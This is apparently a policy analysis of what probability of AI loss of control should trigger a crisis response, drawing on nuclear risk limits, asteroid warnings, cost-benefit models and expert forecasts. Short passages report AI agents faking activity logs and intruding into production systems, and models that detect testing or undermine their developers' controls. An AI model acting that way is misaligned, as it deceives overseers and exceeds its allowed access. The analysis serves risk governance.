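Koessler and colleagues report that the UK's nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), taking into account the plant's benefits and the cost of reducing the risk further.

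In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reasoned from risks that people already accepted. A risk of death of about one in 1,000 per year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. HSE made this the limit for workers. It judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, which gave one in 10,000, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home.

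The factor of ten was a judgement, and HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations, partly because the industry could achieve and measure it. HSE also distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk to gain some benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it where possible.

These limits protect each individual, so they do not directly account for how many people one accident could kill. Other limits do, such as a formula from the UK's Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers (IGEM). It sets the maximum tolerable frequency of an accident at 0.01/*N* per year, where *N* is the number of people the accident could kill. An accident that could kill 50 people may therefore happen at most once in 5,000 years, and one that could kill 1,000 at most once in 100,000 years. At the limit, the expected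 number of deaths is always 0.01 per year. The broadly acceptable frequency is 100 times lower than the maximum. IGEM acknowledges that its chart has "no specific provenance", though it matches HSE's figure for 50 deaths.

### Asteroids: a probability that triggers a response

Asteroid defence is the closest precedent for a misalignment threshold. Two international groups handle the warnings, both established on the recommendation of the United Nations. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids and issues alerts, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) plans how space agencies might respond. They use three thresholds, which SMPAG accepted in 2017:

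| Response | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | No limit |
| Authorities start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives the reasons for these thresholds. Most objects larger than 10 metres could have some effect on the ground. The 1% figure is a compromise between "not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". SMPAG adds that people and governments can understand the figure, and that an alert shows the network is working. Preparation on the ground starts at 10% because planners first need a reasonable idea of where the asteroid might land. Planning for space missions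 starts at a lower probability because they take decades to prepare.

None of this is a calculation of the best cut-off. The choice was reasonable mainly because the first response takes little effort. IAWN sends out a notice, and astronomers keep observing.

### The case of 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first real test of these thresholds. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth, and astronomers soon realised it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. IAWN estimated its size at 40–90 metres. An impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 km away.

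Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described the preparations in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025). Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian-based service NEODyS, were separately calculating the probability of impact. When it reached about 0.5%, they compared their data and methods. They agreed that small differences between their results were fine but that they should all cross 1% at the same time. The table below combines Farnocchia's dates with those in IAWN's notices and the statements on SMPAG's website.

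| Date (2025) | Probability of impact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | About 0.5% | NASA and ESA specialists meet because the probability is rising |
| 27 January | 1.2% | All three centres cross 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the UN and SMPAG |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG decides it is too early for immediate action |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG considers it premature to recommend missions |
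| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN keeps watching to confirm the drop |
| 23 February | 0.004% | Astronomers see no significant risk for the next century |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues an all-clear |

IAWN had told governments in its notification, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), that the probability could rise to a few tens of percent by April but would more likely fall below 1%. It could predict this because astronomers work out the region through which the asteroid might pass, then calculate the probability from the share of that region that Earth takes up. As ESA (2025) explained on the day of the peak, new observations shrink the region, so Earth's share grows for as long as Earth remains inside it.

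Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 1 million km long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km wide and covers 1.3% of the line, so the probability of impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.25%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If the next observations leave Earth off the line, the probability drops to zero. The probability of impact for Apophis, a much larger asteroid, briefly reached 2.7% in 2004 before further observations ruled out the danger.

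A rise like this therefore doesn't justify expecting another. If the estimates are accurate on average, a tenth of the asteroids whose estimated chance of impact reaches 10% will hit Earth. So at most 13% of asteroids rated at 1.3% can reach 10%, because otherwise more than 1.3% of them would hit. Detlef Koschny, SMPAG's chair, told Scientific American during the rise that he "would not be worried".

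The same logic shows how many false alarms to expect. Farnocchia notes that an asteroid of this size hits Earth about once in 5,000 years, so a 1% chance of impact should arise about once in 50 years. That means about 100 alerts for every impact, 99 of them for asteroids that miss. Governments can accept this because an alert at 1% doesn't commit them to launching a mission or evacuating anyone.

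Applying the thresholds still took some judgement. Estimates of the asteroid's size ranged from below to above SMPAG's 50-metre limit, and SMPAG met to discuss it anyway. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope later gave a size of about 60 metres. Before the peak, IAWN (2025) agreed to notify governments again if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. In the last case, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 for another good look from the ground, and governments would have needed to know that the uncertainty would last.

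The type of harm also mattered. The asteroid could still have hit the Moon for another year. According to IAWN's *Summary* (2026) of its February meeting, impacts elsewhere than on Earth do not require a formal alert, although a threat to people there could change this. Soon afterwards, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reported that the asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km, give or take 800 km.

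### Why the numbers do not transfer directly

The first obstacle is that loss of control of AI has neither a record of large past cases nor an established theory to check an estimate against. The British aviation regulators started from a known accident rate, and HSE could draw on records of component failures. Astronomers have no comparable record of large impacts, but they know the laws of motion and can check their predictions. When the Webb telescope found 2024 YR4 again in February 2026, the asteroid was half a standard deviation from its predicted position.

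HSE could not quantify some risks, such as operators misunderstanding what a reactor is doing. It judged that such factors would increase the likelihood of a large release of radioactivity by less than a factor of ten. That adjustment was reasonable because the rest of the calculation was sound, whereas nobody can quantify most of the risk from misalignment.

Unlike an asteroid, an AI model might also react to being observed, since some models can tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). More observations of the asteroid in February 2025 were bound to bring the estimated impact risk closer to the truth. With AI, a safe model and a deceptive one could both pass test after test, and the estimated risk would fall in both cases. HSE faced a milder version of this problem with people who might deliberately disable a reactor's safety systems, but it reasoned that competent managers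 could hardly fail to notice a determined attempt. That assumption is much weaker for AI agents, some of which faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face incident.

Asteroid defence also usually has more time than a loss-of-control response. SMPAG could put off a decision in February 2025 because the possible impact was almost eight years away. By contrast, OpenAI's agents had already been inside Hugging Face's production systems for eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests.

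### Why the unit matters

AI has no agreed unit of exposure. Aviation and nuclear power have natural ones in flight-hours and plant-years, and the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a single possible impact date. Suppose a developer copied aviation's limit and allowed each AI agent a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe. A million agents running all year would work for 8.76 billion hours, so the expected number of catastrophes would be about nine a year.

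A limit per model release looks more sensible but has a similar problem. If each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 releases is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to limit each release to about 0.05%. The British regulators did the same when they divided their limit among 100 possible failures.

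The risks may well not be independent. The total risk would be only 1% if all 20 models had the same hidden flaw and that flaw would cause a catastrophe either at the first release or never, and 20% if the risks never overlapped. A developer that sets a limit per release therefore needs to state how many releases it expects and how far their risks depend on one another. Even then, the limit would not cover models that do harm before release, like the research model that did most of the hacking in July.

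The scale of harm creates an even larger discrepancy. If a loss of control killed everyone, each person's risk of dying from it would equal the probability of the event, so HSE's limit for individuals would allow a probability of one in 10,000 per year. IGEM's formula, applied to 8 billion deaths, would allow about one in 800 billion, though this extrapolates far beyond its chart, which ends at 1,000 deaths. The two limits differ by a factor of 80 million, even though both come from the same country's safety tradition. Anyone borrowing a number would first have to decide which limit fits.

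### What borrowed limits can still show

Supporters of borrowing can reply that these limits show what risks societies knowingly accept. Nobody has asked the public what probability of an AI catastrophe it would accept, so past decisions about other hazards are some of the best evidence available. HSE also set a precedent for extending the limits when it applied its nuclear framework to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It reported that the consultation had identified no area where the proposed criteria would create difficulties.

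The reply is convincing when the estimated risk is far from the limit. If a developer put the risk of human extinction from its models at 1% per year, it would be imposing 100 times the maximum risk that HSE would tolerate for a member of the public. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the limit. A borrowed limit is much less helpful for a developer that estimates one in 20,000, which is half the limit, because the uncertainty in the estimate is far greater than its distance from the limit.

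HSE also warned that the same limits may not suit every industry, since people find some hazards more acceptable than others. It argued that the people who bear the risk should make the final judgement, with the best technical advice available. AI could bring larger benefits than a power station, which might justify a higher limit, but the people at risk may have had no say. Deciding how much those benefits should count requires comparing AI's costs and benefits directly, rather than borrowing a limit from another industry.

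Even a well-chosen limit from aviation or nuclear power would not show when to declare a crisis. A regulator that finds a planned reactor too risky can refuse to license it, and the main consequence is a delayed or cancelled power station. The same limit could support a decision to withhold a new AI model, but it would be a poor reason to shut down systems that hospitals and power grids already depend on. The asteroid thresholds do trigger a response, but at 1% the response is a warning and, for larger objects, some planning. The 1% threshold is reasonable because that response is so limited, so a developer could not rely on it to justify an emergency shutdown at the same probability.

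## What cut-off follows from weighing the possible harm against the benefits?

A crisis response is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more harm than it causes. Economists and philosophers have used this comparison to work out how much risk from AI people should accept, and their answers range from under 2% to 97%. The answers differ mostly because they count different things as harms and benefits.

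### The break-even rule

Suppose a government is deciding whether to halt an AI system. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the probability that the system causes a catastrophe if nobody intervenes
- *L*, the loss if the catastrophe happens
- *e*, the share of that loss that intervening would avert
- *C*, the cost of intervening, including any benefits of AI that people would miss

The break-even probability follows in four steps:

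1. Without a halt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*.
2. With a halt, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*, but the government also pays *C*, whether or not the system was dangerous.
3. The halt is worthwhile if the second total is lower than the first, which simplifies to *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.
4. The two sides are equal at *p*\* = *C*/(*eL*). Above this probability, the government should intervene.

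In an example with invented numbers, a halt costs $1 trillion and averts half the loss. If the catastrophe would destroy $10 trillion of wealth, the break-even probability is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%. If it would kill all 8 billion people, and the government values each life at $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion and the break-even probability is 1/(0.5 × 8,000), or 0.025%.

The second cut-off is 800 times lower because the loss is 800 times larger, while the cost and effectiveness of the halt are the same in both cases. A government therefore cannot choose a sensible cut-off until it decides whether its threshold concerns an economic disaster or human extinction, however well it estimates the risk.

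The effectiveness of the halt can matter just as much. If other developers carried on and the halt averted only 5% of the loss, both cut-offs would be ten times higher, at 0.25% for extinction and 200% for the economic disaster. A risk can't exceed 100%, so no level of risk would justify a halt to avert the economic disaster. The same is true whenever *eL* is smaller than *C*.

The formula also supports having several thresholds. A short pause that cost $1 billion and was just as effective would break even at a probability 1,000 times lower than the $1 trillion halt would. A cheaper response would probably avert less of the loss, though, so the gap between the two break-even probabilities would be smaller.

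The formula assumes that the government must act now or never, but waiting for more evidence might be better. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 trillion as equivalent to losing $1 trillion for certain. Many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, and accounting for that would lower the cut-off.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The dollar values in the example are crude because money matters less to people as they get richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, took this into account. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, started from a typical US estimate of about $10 million for the value of a life, or $250,000 per year of life. That is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. (At $10 million per life, the extinction example above would break even at one in 40,000.)

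In Jones's first model, society can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a small chance of human extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. With *v* at 6 and *g* at 10%, the cut-off is 10%/6, or about 1.7% per year. If the risk is 2% per year, society should not use the AI at all. If it is 1%, society should use the AI until people are so rich that *v* reaches 10. Jones says that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

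How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses value. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then stop using the AI after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the total extinction risk is about 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2%.

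Jones's second model is closer to a single decision about a dangerous system. Society either never adopts the AI or adopts it and immediately faces a one-off chance of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% per year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-off risk worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
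|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has an upper limit when risk aversion is 2. If an average American's life today is worth 6 units per year, unlimited wealth would only raise it to 7. People would accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) risk to get there immediately. Ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of the gain anyway, which lowers the cut-off to 7.1%.

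In this model, longer lives justify accepting much more risk than greater wealth does, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cut-off at a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones finds a risk aversion of 1 or less unappealing, since society would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find that their results depend heavily on whether well-being has an upper limit. If it does, a planner acting for humanity would pay large sums to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up transformative AI entirely if some risk remained. If it has no limit, the gains from AI can outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it. The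 agreement between the two papers is only limited confirmation, because both use the same kind of economic model.

### What Jones's model leaves out

A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Jones's paper ignores how much humanity could lose in the far future. Jones does consider giving future generations more weight. The cut-off then falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, because an almost endless future is at stake. But it can rise above 90% if AI also lengthens lives, because every later generation would live longer too.

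The second result is weak because the model includes no other way to get longer lives. If safer AI or ordinary medicine could provide them a century later, waiting would mean losing only a century of the benefit. That is very little compared with an endless future, so someone who cared equally about all generations would accept almost no extra risk to avoid the delay.

Jones also leaves out spending on safety, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the original code. In the corrected version, pausing was sometimes the best choice.

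Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be willing to accept more risk than rich people. A single worldwide cut-off would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. The model also assumes everyone shares in the growth. If the owners of AI companies received most of it, everyone else would face the same risk for a smaller benefit, and their cut-off would be lower.

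Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he notes that this could justify a stricter cut-off.

### Counting the deaths that a delay would allow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts even more weight on longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now.

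His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the probability that everyone dies. The cut-off is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

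A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% per year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. (The actual rate is about 0.8% now, but it will rise as the people alive today grow older.) Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the risk at which waiting any longer stops being worthwhile:

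(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the assumed death rate before launch (2.5% per year), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the assumed rate after a successful launch (about 0.07% per year), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. This formula gives the second column of the table, and the delays come from Bostrom.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
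|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The cut-off is lower when safety work is more productive, because each month of waiting then removes more risk. Similarly, a developer that shuts down a dangerous model in a crisis gains much more if it learns how to fix the model than if it has no plan for making it safe.

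Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3% per year and safety work makes no progress, a starting risk of 50% changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

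The break-even formula can also include deaths that a halt allows by delaying new medicine. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If new medicine could prevent all of those deaths and a one-year halt delayed it by a year, 62 million more people would die. If the halt averted half the risk of losing 8 billion lives, the break-even probability would be 62 million/(0.5 × 8 billion), or about 1.6%, compared with 0.025% when the halt cost $1 trillion. The assumption about medicine is extreme, since new medicines take years to reach everyone and could not prevent every death.

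### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most common criticism is that Bostrom ignores future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argued that this choice largely determines the answer, and that governments do plan for people not yet born, for example when they store nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens, and that philosophers often work out what follows from one moral view at a time. In a 2003 paper, he had shown that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction.

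Bostrom is right about how governments spend their money, but, as the critic answered, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The model can be extended to give humanity's survival beyond the present population a value of its own, which only extinction would destroy. If that value equals the value of everyone alive today living for 1,400 years, the cut-off for launching immediately falls from 97% to 49%. If the value is 100 times as large, the cut-off falls to about 1%.

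This extension assumes that humanity would survive without superintelligence, but other threats such as nuclear war make that uncertain. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from AI against such threats. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who want to survive would accept even more risk. Including future generations therefore lowers the cut-off a great deal but doesn't necessarily bring it to zero.

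Averages can also hide who gains and who loses. Old, sick and poor people generally benefit from an earlier launch, while young and comfortable people can wait with less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. But he also notes that his probability of extinction can be read as the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would then pass his simplest test, because the remaining 3% would live long enough to raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept such a policy, so life expectancy alone cannot determine the cut-off. Bostrom's later models also allow for people valuing each extra year of life less than the last, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

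A pause might not make anyone safer, either. Bostrom lists many ways in which one could backfire:

- Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or to secret military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is more sudden and dangerous.
- A pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause when it matters.
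- A temporary ban could become permanent, and humanity would never get the benefits.

In the break-even formula, the first three reduce *e*, the share of the loss that intervening averts, and could make it negative. The last increases *C*. Bostrom is more positive about a pause by a developer with a clear lead, because such a pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up.

Most of these problems concern a broad moratorium. Shutting down a single model that has started to undermine its developer's controls sacrifices much less and addresses a specific danger, so it could be justified at a much lower probability of harm.

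### When a rival might not stop

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on what a rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries, each choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both. If a country that pauses gets there first, it does so safely.

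The model fixes the probability of catastrophe and asks how bad the catastrophe has to be before a country prefers to pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so losing is worth nothing if the winner takes all. A catastrophe is worth −*K*. (Roussel and colleagues call this cost *C*, which here already stands for the cost of intervening.)

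If the rival pauses, a country should pause too when

*K* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

where *q* is its chance of losing if both pause, and *B* measures how much speed it would gain by racing. If the rival races, the country should pause only when

*K* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the more capable country usually wins (*W* = 1 and *B* = 1.5). The figures are the lowest values of *K* at which each country prefers to pause.

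| | Evenly matched countries | Leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Leader, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds" that can result:

- **Preemption:** both countries race. Evenly matched countries do this if *K* is below 1.6.
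- **Trust:** each country will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. For evenly matched countries, this happens when *K* is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause. Evenly matched countries do so without needing to trust each other if *K* is above 8.9.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With the larger gap, this happens when *K* is between 1.4 and 3.6.

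A country with a comfortable lead gains little from taking risks, so the country that is behind is usually harder to persuade to pause. Pausing also becomes more attractive if the loser of the race does not lose everything, or if the more capable country is less certain to win. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, and so does doubling the uncertainty about who will win.

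Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an older survey, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The typical estimate for extinction alone was about 5%. The 15% is plausible given these answers, but it is a judgement rather than a calculation from them.

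Changing it has a mixed effect. With a 5% risk, evenly matched countries that trust each other would pause only if *K* were above 2.9, up from 1.6. A country facing a rival that races would pause only if *K* were above 5.2, down from 8.9. The second threshold falls because, in the model, taking fewer risks also means gaining less speed.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also argues that the situation is mainly a problem of trust. If superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat any army, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. The paper concludes that countries should prefer mutual restraint if they can verify that others are keeping to it.

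The game model probably makes pausing look too effective, since it assumes a country that pauses will never lose control. It also allows each country only one decision and ends the race as soon as one wins. In reality, the loser might carry on and build its own dangerous system.

Governments would also have to believe that a catastrophe would be harmful enough. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading, and point to open letters by scientists, the 2023 US executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence is fairly weak, because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and a government sacrifices much less by signing a statement of concern than by giving up a race.

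### Would people agree to the risk?

All these models estimate how much risk a planner should accept on everyone's behalf. Another view is that nobody may impose such a risk without the consent of those who would bear it, even if the expected benefits outweigh the risk. Bostrom's comparison with surgery helps to show the difference, because a surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's permission. A company that launched superintelligence would be imposing a risk on 8 billion people, most of whom have not been asked for their permission.

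Beth Barnes, the head of METR, thinks people would refuse even a 1% risk. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that she would expect the world to agree that it is "not worth imposing a whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation to get the benefits of AI sooner. The Irish Times repeated her remark in March 2026 in *‘You should freak out’*, a report on the European Commission's hiring of METR and other outside specialists to help it watch for loss of control.

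Barnes applies this even to someone who cares only about people alive today, whereas in Bostrom's basic model, a cut-off of 1% would be right only if safety work reduced the risk by about 90% per year. But Barnes is predicting what people would accept, and she could be right even if Bostrom's calculation is correct.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This seems true of an ordinary flight, because passengers can take a safer one. It is less clear for drugs, since people with a fatal illness sometimes accept very dangerous treatments. How people would judge the risk from AI may depend on whether they see AI as more like the flight or the treatment.

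Opinion polls give Barnes some support. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. About 60% supported a six-month pause in 2023. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of the paper's authors work there. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

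However, none of these polls asked people what probability of catastrophe they would accept. "Demonstrably safe" could mean a risk of 1% or one in a million. The polls were also about whether to develop superintelligence, so they are weak evidence of whether people would support shutting down AI systems they already use.

Experts and officials have not settled on a number either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 experts in late 2024, about a quarter of them from the public sector. They generally agreed that each threshold should require a justification, but not on how to justify it. Of the four ways offered to justify a risk threshold, weighing costs and benefits received the most support and people's preferences the least, with expert opinion and limits from other industries in between.

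The same experts strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone, with an average agreement of −1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2. They also leaned against leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels of different stakeholders. They seem to want broad participation in the decision without tying the threshold directly to public opinion. Schuett and colleagues did not ask them what level of risk would be acceptable, and none of the laws now in force specifies one.

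Consent would be hard to apply literally. If everyone had to agree, one person could block a technology that might save millions of lives, and future generations cannot consent. A halt also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover. Voters or their representatives would therefore have to decide by some kind of majority, as they do for other risks.

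They would also have to decide in advance, because there would be no time for a vote in an emergency. A legislature could set the cut-off, the measures officials may take once a system crosses it, and how long those measures may last without new approval.

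## How reliable are estimates of the probability of losing control?

The break-even rule requires a value for *p*, the probability of catastrophe if nobody intervenes. Nobody can measure this directly, and experts' estimates for broadly the same outcome range from about 0.1% to 20% by 2100. Some experts judge the probability directly, while others calculate it by splitting the catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by using models that engineers use for accidents at power stations and chemical plants. So far, the inputs to these calculations are also judgements, so the calculations are less rigorous than they look.

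### Surveys of AI researchers

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The outcome can't be more likely to happen through loss of control than to happen at all, so at least one of these medians must be wrong.

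The general public's estimates are far more sensitive to wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, asked for extinction risk as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead and gave different example probabilities, the median fell to one in 15 million.

Medians also don't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in a December 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Those who answer may not be typical either. Only 17% of the researchers approached for a 2022 survey replied, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to reply.

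Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports on a panel of 272 experts, convened by MIT researchers, that judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, which makes its estimates sound far more pessimistic than those of the other surveys. A large enough wave of cybercrime would count, even if no one lost control of an AI system.

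### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, FRI ran a tournament to find out whether experts and skilled forecasters would agree if they had time to discuss their reasons. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting short-term events, mostly political and economic ones. From June to October, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote down their arguments.

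Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for the long-range questions FRI used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for matching other forecasters even when those forecasters are wrong.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

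| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100, and 200 times for extinction by 2030. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

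One participant guessed that about half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century. The forecasts partly support this, because the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimated probability of extinction when they had to assume that AI would match human abilities by 2070. The superforecasters also had reason to doubt the experts' independence, since about 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long been worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had no record of predicting technical change over decades. Participants also complained that some colleagues gave careless answers, such as a higher probability for 2030 than for 2050.

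FRI then brought together a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two sides looked for events before 2030 that would change each other's minds. Neither side changed its estimate much, and they expected even one of the best events they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

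The participants were well informed, had plenty of time and wanted to understand each other, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to trigger a crisis response at an agreed probability.

### Panels that separate slow and rapid progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer FRI project in which the same panel of 339 experts makes monthly forecasts about AI. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts rather than from each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts would help measure this disagreement more precisely but wouldn't settle who is right.

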